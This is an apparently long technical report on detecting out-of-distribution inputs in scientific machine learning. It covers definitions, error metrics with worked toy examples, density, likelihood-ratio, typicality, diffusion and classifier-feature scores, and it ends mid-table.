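# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs in scientific machine learning, one data type at a time and jointly

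## What it means for an input to lie outside the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained model is unlike the data from which the model learned. It matters in scientific machine learning, where researchers use models trained on measurements or simulations to forecast, measure and classify, because such a model returns an answer for any input of the right shape. For example, a network trained only on galaxies will assign a galaxy type to a blank frame. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term to 2017, but the problem is much older. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that seems to "deviate markedly from other members of the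 sample". Every detector still has to settle how to measure the deviation and how much of it counts as marked, both of which, they point out, the definition leaves open.

### Three models and the data behind them

An emulator is a network that replaces a numerical solver. Given the present state of a physical field, such as the temperature in a solid or the flow of a fluid, it predicts a later state. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) trained an emulator on waves in two dimensions. They generated random starting states using two settings, the number of spatial frequencies and the rate at which their strength falls off. For the test, they drew these settings from wider ranges than in training. The wave equation holds for any starting state, but the network only interpolates between its training examples, so its accuracy can fall as the starting state moves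 away from them.

Other networks infer a simulator's parameters from data. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to reaction times in psychological experiments. They trained a network on many simulated pairs of parameters and data. Given a set of reaction times, it returns a posterior, a probability distribution over the parameter values that could have produced them. The simulator did not include the occasional late responses of people whose minds wander. The network's posterior nearly matched that of a slower standard method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, on data that fitted the simulator, but differed considerably on data with late responses. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for this kind of inference, the network may no longer estimate the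 quantity it was built to estimate when the gap between simulation and reality is severe.

Astronomers also train networks that take several data types, or modalities, at once, such as a galaxy's image and its spectrum, which records brightness at each wavelength. In *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, Zhao and Ting (2026) describe a common arrangement in which an encoder compresses the measurements into a vector of numbers, called the embedding, and a simpler network predicts physical properties or a galaxy's type from that vector.

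The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples came. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from any other. For the wave emulator, the training distribution is the random recipe, which we can write down. For the reaction-time network, it is the distribution of what the simulator produces when its parameters are drawn from their prior, the spread of values that the scientist considers plausible. Nobody can write down the distribution for the galaxies, because it depends on the sky, the telescope, the processing and the choice of objects to label. Zhao and Ting note that trustworthy labels cover a small and often biased fraction of what the surveys record.

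Some authors require more than a difference between the two distributions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and wrote one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers. Let p be the training distribution and q another. Then q is OOD if, for every δ between 0 and 1 and every ε > 0, however small, some region holds more than δ of q's probability and less than ε of p's. In effect, the two distributions must barely overlap. Photographs of cars meet this condition when the training data are pictures of animals. The wider wave test does not, because its ranges contain the training ranges, so some of its starting states are typical of the training data. Many scientific shifts probably overlap in this way. The looser definition includes them, but it also counts some inputs as OOD that look exactly like training data.

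### Familiar things that look different, and new things

In a covariate shift, known kinds of objects change in appearance, as when a survey moves to a telescope with blurrier images. In a semantic shift, the inputs include kinds of objects absent from the training data, such as an unseen type of galaxy. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, a covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not that of labels, P(Y), while a semantic shift changes both.

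Yang, Zhou and Liu report in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the literature clearly treats semantic shift as OOD but has no consensus on covariate shift. Image classification researchers usually don't count covariate shift as OOD. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treat a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because a good classifier should still recognise the dog. The survey by Yang and colleagues allows for exceptions by defining OOD more broadly, as any input to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". It gives medical images as a case where the user may want predictions only for inputs that match the training data.

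Scientific measurement is closer to the medical case. Zhao and Ting explain that a network trained on simulations and then applied to real observations of the sky may face simultaneous changes in the physics, the noise, the instrument's response, the calibration and the population of objects. If calibration drift shifts the network's estimate of a star's temperature, the estimate is wrong, and there is no class label that could remain correct. When the output is a number or a field, there is also no list of classes that a new input could fall outside. For example, a storm stronger than any in the training data is a familiar kind of event with unfamiliar values. The rest of this report therefore counts both kinds of shift as OOD.

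Near OOD inputs resemble the training data and far OOD inputs do not, but researchers draw the line in different places. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues went by content, counting pictures of other objects as near and pictures of digits, textures and scenery as far. Content did not clearly separate near from far for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, so they sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Good results on ImageNet's far group therefore partly reflect how the group was chosen. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes a detector for image classifiers, reserves "near" for new classes in a familiar style and "far" for new classes whose style has changed too. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), a theoretical work, defines far OOD by distance, requiring that the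 regions where the training and OOD distributions place any probability lie more than a fixed distance apart.

### A rare draw and a draw from elsewhere

Suppose that ring galaxies make up one in ten thousand training images. Another ring galaxy drawn from the training distribution is rare, but it is in-distribution (ID) by definition. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) also distinguish rarity from distribution shift in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They write that anomaly detection looks for inputs that differ significantly from the rest, and that these may simply come from sparse regions of the training distribution. Conversely, a draw from another distribution can land where training examples are plentiful.

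Whether an input is OOD depends on which distribution it came from, but a detector has only the input itself, which limits how well any method can do. *ReAct* (2021), which introduced a widely cited detector, observes that if the in-distribution and OOD distributions are identical, no method can do better than random guessing. Even when they only partly overlap, perfect detection is impossible in general, according to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*.

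*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) notes that when an observation falls in the extreme tail of a simulator's output, the network has to extrapolate from its training simulations. The paper is about simulators that are wrong, but a rare draw from a correct one also leaves the network with few nearby training examples. A user may well want the ring galaxy flagged, although a benchmark would count that flag as an error. This conflict is sharpest for critical events, meaning rare real events for which a wrong inference has serious consequences. A record storm may be an extreme draw from the old climate or an ordinary draw from a new one, and one storm is not enough to tell which.

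### From scores to error rates

A detector gives each input x a score S(x) and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold λ. The table shows ten inputs to an imaginary galaxy classifier and their invented scores. A higher score means the input is more abnormal.

| Input | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Face-on spiral | ID | 0.05 |
| Elliptical | ID | 0.10 |
| Edge-on spiral | ID | 0.20 |
| Barred spiral | ID | 0.25 |
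| Gravitationally lensed galaxy, a type absent from training | OOD (semantic, near) | 0.30 |
| Faint elliptical | ID | 0.40 |
| Spiral seen through another telescope | OOD (covariate) | 0.60 |
| Ring galaxy, rare in training | ID | 0.70 |
| Star filed as a galaxy by mistake | OOD (semantic) | 0.80 |
| Blank frame | OOD (far) | 0.95 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags four inputs. One of them, the ring galaxy, is ID, so the false alarm rate is 1 in 6, or 17%. The detector misses the lensed galaxy, so the miss rate is 1 in 4, or 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but doubles the miss rate to 50%. The definition of OOD matters as much as the threshold. If the spiral from the other telescope counted as ID, as it would in the image benchmarks, the same detector at 0.50 would have two false alarms among seven ID inputs, or 29%.

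AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID one, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Here, the 4 OOD inputs and 6 ID inputs form 24 pairs. The lensed galaxy has the higher score in four of its six pairs, the other-telescope spiral in five, and the star and the blank frame in all six. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

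FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. With only six ID inputs, all six must pass to reach 95%, so the threshold moves to just above 0.70. Two of the four OOD inputs, the lensed galaxy and the spiral from another telescope, then also pass, so FPR95 is 50%.

FPR stands for "false positive rate", but papers differ on which class is positive. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found that some papers treat ID inputs as positive, others treat OOD inputs as positive, and some don't specify. If OOD is positive, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. Catching all four OOD inputs in the table requires lowering the threshold to 0.30, where the faint elliptical and the ring galaxy are wrongly flagged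 and FPR95 is 33% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under either convention. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) adds that papers cite one another while switching between the two versions without explanation. Usage still varies in 2026, with *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treating ID as positive and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, treating anomalies as positive. From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted, so lower is better. *In or Out?* (2023), a re-examination of the ImageNet tests, uses the same definition.

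A user in the field needs one threshold for all inputs, but benchmarks often set a new one for each OOD test set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors for CIFAR-10 with a single threshold, chosen to give a 5% false alarm rate. The detector ODIN missed 4.3% of a set of other small photographs, 11.4% of a set of scenes and 50.9% of a set of house numbers. The detector SNGP missed 14.1%, 5.0% and 5.0% of the same sets, respectively. Zhang and colleagues place house numbers in the far group, but that did not make them easy for ODIN to detect.

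Since the OOD inputs are unknown in advance, the threshold generally has to come from ID data. Raonić and colleagues scored wave predictions, with low scores meaning abnormal, and flagged those more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median score of 32 training examples. If such scores followed a bell curve, that rule would flag about 7% of ID inputs. Raonić and colleagues call scores between 1.5 and 3 standard deviations below the median "critical", a label unrelated to critical events.

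### Where a detector can sit

Between the observation and the model's answer there are four places to attach a detector, and each exposes different trouble.

| Place | What the detector scores | Trouble that can show there |
|---|---|---|
| On each data type | The image alone and the spectrum alone, as raw values or as the network's features | An overexposed image |
| On the combined input | Image and spectrum together | An ordinary image paired with an ordinary spectrum of a different galaxy |
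| On the input with the prediction | The starting wave and the emulator's later wave | A prediction that does not belong with its starting state |
| Between observation and simulator | Real reaction times against simulated ones | Late responses that the simulator never produces |

A detector can look in more than one of these places. Schmitt and colleagues look for a mismatch with the simulator inside the network's own summary of the data, so their detector uses both features and the simulator. Their work also shows that an observation can be "out of simulation" even when the simulator is sound. A simulator is misspecified if no parameter setting reproduces the process behind the real data. But even a well-specified simulator can leave the network badly trained if the prior rarely produces parameters like the true ones.

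### Where the views divide

Researchers disagree about whether scoring data types jointly adds anything to scoring them separately. If a galaxy's image is paired with another galaxy's spectrum, separate detectors may accept both, while a joint detector can catch the mismatch. This example doesn't show how often such mismatches occur, or whether modeling the data types together makes a detector less sensitive to a simple fault in one of them.

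It is also unsettled whether unusual inputs are the ones on which models fail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) studies proteins with a small molecule bound to them. It reports that when a generative model gave a complex low likelihood, a separate network's prediction of its binding strength had a larger error, on average. There can still be inputs that look familiar but have large errors, and inputs that look unusual but have small ones. Raonić and colleagues count both as failures of a score.

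Telling rare real events from faults is even harder, because either can produce a high score. In the toy table, the ring galaxy scores 0.70, between the spiral from the other telescope and the misfiled star, so no single threshold separates it from both. The lensed galaxy, which an astronomer might value most, scores lower than a faint elliptical.

A test with few critical events can measure the miss rate only coarsely. With four OOD inputs, such as four lensed galaxies or four record storms, the miss rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so a single input changes it by 25 points. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, also depends on how common OOD inputs are in actual use. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) models incoming data as a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, but has to leave the proportion of OOD inputs as an unknown.

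## Scoring each data type by how rare its values are

A neural network's predictions rest on little evidence in regions where it has seen few training examples. Engineers were reluctant to use neural networks in industry because nobody could show that they would stay reliable in routine use, and *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) identified novel inputs as an important source of errors. Bishop used the scarcity of training examples near an input to measure its novelty, and tested the measure on a network that monitored oil flow in multiphase pipelines. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes his rule as a threshold on density. The user estimates the density p(x) of the training data and accepts an input only if p(x) exceeds a cut-off λ. If the accepted region holds 95% of the training distribution's probability,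 the false alarm rate is 5%.

An observatory that collects images and spectra can run one such detector on each. Neither detector needs labels or examples of OOD inputs, so the whole archive can serve as training data. If the image scores as ordinary and the spectrum doesn't, the astronomer knows to check the spectrograph first. An object with no spectrum still gets an image score, whereas a joint detector needs some way to handle the missing spectrum. Some scores also show which part of the input is anomalous. In *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, a generative model located the anomalies that had made another network fail to outline the liver in scans.

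### Computing a score

A Gaussian mixture describes the data as several bell-shaped clusters. The density is p(x) = Σ wₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ), where wₖ is the share of the data in cluster k, μₖ is its centre and Σₖ its spread. The score is −log p(x). For example, a single measurement might have two equally common clusters centred at 0 and 10, each with standard deviation 1. An input at 0 has a density of about 0.2 and scores 1.6. An input at 5 has a density of about 0.0000015 and scores 13.4, even though 5 is the average of all the data.

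Nearest-neighbour scoring doesn't use a density model. It computes the distance from the input to every training example and uses the k-th smallest distance as the score. With training values of 0, 1, 2 and 10 and k = 2, an input at 4 has distances of 2, 3, 4 and 6, so it scores 3. These distances depend on the units. In a table of stars, differences in temperature in kelvin would far outweigh differences in mass in solar masses unless the user rescaled the columns.

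An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate an input from the rest. Each tree takes a random sample of training rows, often 256, picks a column at random and cuts it at a random point between its smallest and largest values. It repeats this within each part until the rows are isolated. Unusual inputs take few cuts to isolate. The score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of cuts over all trees and c is the number expected for a typical row, about 10.2 for 256 rows. An input that needs 4 cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that needs 10.2 scores 0.5.

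An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. After training on ID data, it should reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly, so the score is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the input and its reconstruction. Suppose a spectrum has brightnesses of 1.0, 1.0 and 5.0 at three wavelengths, and the reconstruction has 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.01 and 14.44, so nearly all of the score comes from the third wavelength.

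A normalising flow is an invertible network f that turns each input x into a vector z of the same size, trained so that z follows a standard Gaussian. The density then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term accounts for stretching. Where f spreads a small region of inputs over a larger region of the Gaussian, the small region receives more probability, so its density is higher. Flows such as Glow consist largely of layers that scale and shift half of their input by amounts computed from the other half, because these layers are easy to invert and their stretching is easy to compute.

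A diffusion model learns to recover clean data from copies with varying amounts of Gaussian noise added. *SCOPED* (2025), a detector based on these models, explains that this amounts to learning the gradient of the log density at each noise level, which is the direction in which a noisy input would become more probable. Running the denoising as a deterministic flow gives a likelihood. The user can also add noise to an input, let the network remove it, and score the input by how much the result differs from the original.

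The data type narrows the choice. The table gives reasonable starting points, along with a weakness of each.

| Data type | Starting point | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Reconstruction by an autoencoder or diffusion model | Smooth inputs, such as blank frames, can be easy to rebuild |
| Spectra | Gaussian mixture or nearest neighbours after compression to a few numbers | Compression may discard a narrow line |
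| Time series | Autoencoder on windows of fixed length | A slow drift may look normal within every window |
| Sequences | A model that predicts each element from those before it | Overall composition can dominate the score |
| Tables | Isolation forest, or nearest neighbours after rescaling | Taking the logarithm of a column can change the ranking |

Simple models are worth trying even for images. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommends guarding against a deep model's failures by comparing its results with those of a single Gaussian or a lower-dimensional Gaussian model.

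### Bacteria and their background

A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA in a blood sample could speed up the diagnosis of infections, but *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown. In the paper's test, ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 were in-distribution, 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 were used for tuning, and 60 discovered later were the OOD test set. Ren, Liu and colleagues cut the genomes into pieces of 250 letters and trained a network to predict each letter from the preceding ones. The log-likelihood of a piece, which is the sum of the log probabilities the network gave to its letters, separated known from unknown bacteria poorly, with an AUROC of 0.626.

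The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. This misleads the detector. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives each G or C a probability of 0.3 and each A or T a probability of 0.2. A random piece with 70% GC then has a log-likelihood of −331. A piece from a known bacterium with 50% GC would have −352 from its composition alone. Even if its characteristic patterns raise that by 10, to −342, the detector still rates the random piece as more familiar.

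Now subtract the log-likelihoods from a background model that captures only composition, −331 and −352. The random piece is left with 0 and the known one with 10, which is the right order. This difference is the log of a likelihood ratio:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Here, p is the model trained on the known bacteria and p₀ is the background model. The detector flags inputs with a low ratio of p to p₀. The correction assumes that each input splits into independent background and meaningful parts, and that both models describe the background equally well. To obtain p₀, Ren and colleagues trained the same kind of network on sequences with letters replaced at random, usually 10–20% of them. This destroys the characteristic patterns but preserves much of the composition.

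The ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755, compared with 0.697 for the best classifier-based method that Ren and colleagues tried. This is still well short of a dependable diagnostic tool. At a threshold that classified 80% of one group correctly, the raw likelihood misclassified 66% of the other group and the ratio 47%. Bacteria that were genetically further from the training classes were easier to detect. The tuning also used real OOD bacteria, which weakens the claim that this approach needs none, although Ren and colleagues showed that the replacement rate can also be set with simulated OOD data.

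### When unfamiliar images look more probable

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) presents the main objection to density scores. The researchers trained Glow on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles and computed likelihoods for images of house numbers. They reported these in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits per image higher for house numbers, although Glow was not trained on them.

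The same thing happened when they trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It also happened with two other kinds of generative model, and it persisted throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, likelihood gave AUROCs of about 0.09 both for Fashion-MNIST versus MNIST and for CIFAR-10 versus house numbers, far worse than guessing. A blank telescope frame could therefore be scored as the most typical image of the night.

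Background statistics account for part of the failure. For the clothing pictures and digits, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's likelihood and its share of black pixels. Their ratio raised the AUROC to 0.994 for the digits and 0.93 for the house numbers. The models' architecture also seems to contribute. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that flows with convolutional layers respond mainly to fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which unrelated images can share.

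### Typical inputs and the most probable input

Another reply is that the input with the highest density is not a typical one. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the centre. But the volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r^(d−1). The probability in the shell is proportional to the product of the two, which peaks near r = √d. With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, nearly all draws lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre. If the centre were a plain grey image, its density would be about e^1536 times that of a typical draw, yet the model would hardly ever generate anything like it.

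*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a test. The test averages −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and flags the batch if the result is too far above or below the training average, so likelihoods that are too high can also trigger a flag. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and every ten-image batch, compared with 1% of in-distribution batches.

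Batches of ten are much better suited to detecting a drifting instrument, which affects every exposure in a night, than to detecting a single odd galaxy. Larger batches don't always help. When the researchers trained a flow on celebrity faces, its likelihoods for faces and CIFAR-10 images overlapped almost completely, so the test could not tell them apart even with batches of 200.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject typicality as an explanation for these failures. Their example uses sequences of independent ones and zeros, where each element has a 75% chance of being a one. The sequence of all ones is the most probable, but it isn't in the typical set, which contains sequences with about 75% ones. Replacing one of those typical sequences with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size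 with slightly more probability. They conclude that small size and high probability cannot justify using the typical set, rather than another set, to define which data are normal.

Another explanation for why density models assign high density to OOD inputs is error in the fitted model. House numbers would not be expected in even an infinite sample from the CIFAR-10 distribution, so a correct model would give them zero density. But a small error can give invalid images more density than valid ones. Suppose there are a million valid images, all equally likely, and 10,000 invalid ones. If a model wrongly spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the invalid images, each gets a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any valid image. 99% of the model's samples are still valid, and the average log-likelihood of valid images falls by only 0.01. A density model can therefore produce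 good samples and have a good likelihood on held-out data but still fail to detect OOD inputs.

On this account, the typicality test works because it happens to correct for a known error. A better-fitted model would solve the problem if fitting error is the cause, but not if high-density regions really do contain OOD inputs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath concede that their assumption about CIFAR-10 and house numbers cannot be tested.

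Kamkari and colleagues describe how a region can have high density but negligible probability, and how to detect inputs from such regions. For example, a model's ID data might form a flat disc in three dimensions, with a width of 1 and a thickness of 0.0001, while the model also places one thousandth of its probability on a needle of length 1 and thickness 0.0001, far from the disc. The needle's volume is so small that its density is about ten times the disc's. The two differ in local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data can vary around a point, which is 1 in the needle and 2 in the disc. Their detector accepts an input only if both its likelihood and this dimension are high, and they report results that match or beat those of other methods using the same models. The method suits simple out-of-distribution inputs such as blank or smooth images, where likelihood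 alone failed worst.

### Densities depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee anomaly detection, because its ranking of inputs depends on how the data are written down. Suppose a survey records the brightness x of stars, with a density of 0.2 at x = 1 and 0.01 at x = 100. The bright star looks 20 times rarer than the faint one. If the survey records log₁₀ x instead, each density is multiplied by x ln 10, which gives 0.46 for the faint star and 2.3 for the bright one. The faint star now looks five times rarer. Astronomers use both linear and logarithmic brightness scales.

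The problem extends beyond the choice of scale. Le Lan and Dinh show that an invertible change of coordinates can make the data's density uniform, so that density scores and typicality tests both rate every input as equally normal. Other changes can produce almost any ranking of the inputs. A change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution the same. They propose that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently powerful model, whether a detector flags an input should not depend on the coordinates, a requirement that density thresholds fail.

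The likelihood ratio p(x)/p₀(x) does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing them multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. In the example of the stars, if a background model had densities of 0.1 and 0.001, the ratios would be 2 and 10 on either scale. But the user must choose the background, which amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed. Using Bishop's threshold also involves such a guess, since it is equivalent to using a ratio with a uniform background in the chosen coordinates.

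Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that an input with zero density under the training distribution has zero density in any coordinates, so a perfect model would still rank it below every possible ID input. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data makes the density positive everywhere. This matters especially for scientific data, because real instruments add noise. But scientists don't choose coordinates at random. A scale on which measurement errors are about equal everywhere gives distances and densities a physical meaning. The objection means that users have to justify their scale, but it doesn't make every density score arbitrary.

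### No detector works against everything

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no detector can beat random guessing against every possible OOD distribution, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution. A detector reduces each input to one number, so many different inputs get the same score. An OOD distribution can rearrange probability among inputs that share a score without changing how often each score occurs. For example, suppose the training data follow a round two-dimensional Gaussian, and the OOD data are the same points moved onto a diagonal line through the centre, each keeping its distance from the centre. The Gaussian's density depends only on that distance, so a detector that scores inputs by density gives both datasets the same distribution of scores, and its AUROC is 0.5.

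*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* proves that, even when ID and OOD data do not overlap, no algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs in every case if its family of detectors has limited complexity and can accept an unlimited number of inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) concludes from such results that learning requires some structure linking ID and OOD data, or restrictions on the detectors.

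These theorems rule out a universal detector, but a laboratory rarely needs one. It can list the faults its instrument is known to produce, such as saturation, stray light and calibration drift, and choose a score that responds to them. If it can also specify the distribution of the faulty data, the likelihood ratio between normal and faulty data catches the most faults possible at any given false alarm rate. This guarantee does not extend to unknown phenomena. The proof by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath applies to any single score, including those based on network features or joint scores as well as densities.

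### Diffusion-based scores in 2025 and 2026

Raw likelihood is also unreliable for detecting out-of-distribution inputs when it comes from a diffusion model instead of a flow. Kamkari and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on clothing pictures gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) likewise reports that exact diffusion likelihoods have the same limitations as other likelihood scores. Much recent work therefore uses other quantities from the same networks.

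Reconstruction error is the most common of these, but it has a similar weakness. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out in *DUO* that a diffusion model may rebuild OOD inputs as well as ID ones, or even better. They add a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are during denoising, which remains informative when reconstruction error is misleading. In their tests, the combination improved AUROC by an average of about 6 percentage points over the strongest alternatives. *EigenScore* (2025) instead measures how uncertain the denoiser is about the clean image behind a noisy one. This uncertainty should be higher for unfamiliar inputs.

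Typicality has also returned in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which uses a continuous normalising flow to map ID inputs to Gaussian noise and tests whether a new input ends up as typical noise. In 2019 experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, a cruder test of this kind checked only the distance from the centre of the Gaussian. With a flow trained on clothing pictures, it missed every batch of handwritten digits but caught nearly all batches of letters. Noise can lie at a typical distance from the centre and still contain patterns, so a test of its full distribution can use information that the distance test ignores.

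No score has proved best overall. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports trade-offs between detecting near and far OOD inputs and finds that no single score does well on both, which is a reason to combine several statistics. Even plain diffusion likelihood can work on data other than photographs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, the likelihoods of protein complexes closely followed a separate bioinformatic measure of how similar each test set was to the training data. However, Raonić and colleagues found that likelihood computed from the input alone failed on fluid flows. A good result on molecules is therefore weak evidence that a score will work on any other data type, and a laboratory has to test the score on its own measurements, including examples of the faults it expects.

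## Scoring each data type by the trained network's features and outputs

A density model of raw images or spectra has to account for every detail, including those irrelevant to the scientist's question. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures how common each breed is would typically rate a dog as 100 times more abnormal than a cat, which doesn't help a user who wants to detect other animals. That user needs a coarser description that keeps only the relevant differences. A trained classifier's embedding is roughly such a description, because training favours features that help tell the classes apart.

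Scores based on the classifier also take little computation, because the classifier computes its features and outputs anyway. Most need no retraining, so a laboratory can keep a network it has already validated. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that such scores can assess each observation as it arrives with little computing, whereas methods that compare batches must wait for enough data. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, cites earlier results in which methods that need no retraining did no worse than those that require extra training. The same formulas work on features that combine several data types, but in this section each network takes only one type as input.

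### Scores from the outputs

A classifier's last layer gives each class k a number fₖ(x), called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k|x) = exp fₖ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

The simplest detector flags an input if its largest class probability is low, so the score is S(x) = 1 − maxₖ p(k|x). In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that this maximum softmax probability separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. They also warned against reading the probability as confidence, because their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%.

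Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose a galaxy classifier gives one image logits of 10, 5 and 2 for its three classes, and another image 6, 1 and −2. The top probability is 0.993 in both cases, because only the differences between logits count. The energy score keeps the level:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp fₖ(x)

The images have energies of −10.0 and −6.0, and a higher energy means a more abnormal input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows that the log of the top probability equals the top logit plus the energy: log maxₖ p(k|x) = maxₖ fₖ(x) + E(x). Familiar inputs tend to have a larger top logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19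 and −7.11.

Across six OOD test sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier, scoring inputs by energy instead of softmax reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and softmax had the higher AUROC on textures and house numbers. Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the inputs, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Adding the same amount to all of an input's logits changes the energy but not the classification loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine the energy. They therefore also fine-tuned the network to give a large collection of unrelated images high energy, which cut the average FPR95 to 3.3%. This fine-tuning requires outlier images that resemble the inputs the detector will receive.

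### Scores from the features

Feature scores usually use the vector z that enters the last layer. The Mahalanobis score measures how far z is from the nearest class mean, relative to how much the training features vary in each direction:

S(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here, μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c and Σ is the covariance of the features around their class means. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input 2 units from the nearest mean along the first feature scores 1, while an input 2 units away along the second scores 16.

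The nearest-neighbour score applies the rule from the previous section to features instead of raw values. It rescales z to length 1 and takes the distance to the k-th nearest training vector. It can handle classes whose features form several clusters or a curve, which a single mean describes badly. The user has to store the training features and choose k.

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) is a hybrid that combines features with outputs. It starts from the observation that training features vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Let r(x) be the length of the part of z that lies in the directions with little variation. This length is a detector in its own right, called Residual. ViM multiplies it by a constant α, chosen so that α r(x) is about as large as a typical top logit in the training data, and adds the energy:

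S(x) = α r(x) + E(x)

Two images with an energy of −10 get the same energy score. ViM adds a scaled residual to the energy, so if their scaled residuals are 6 and 12, their ViM scores are −4 and 2. The residual can reveal something unusual in directions that barely affect the logits.

### What happens on medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 methods of this kind on medical images. They trained one classifier for each of three tasks and assembled 14 datasets, grouped by type of shift.

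| Benchmark | Classifier's task | Changed appearance | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
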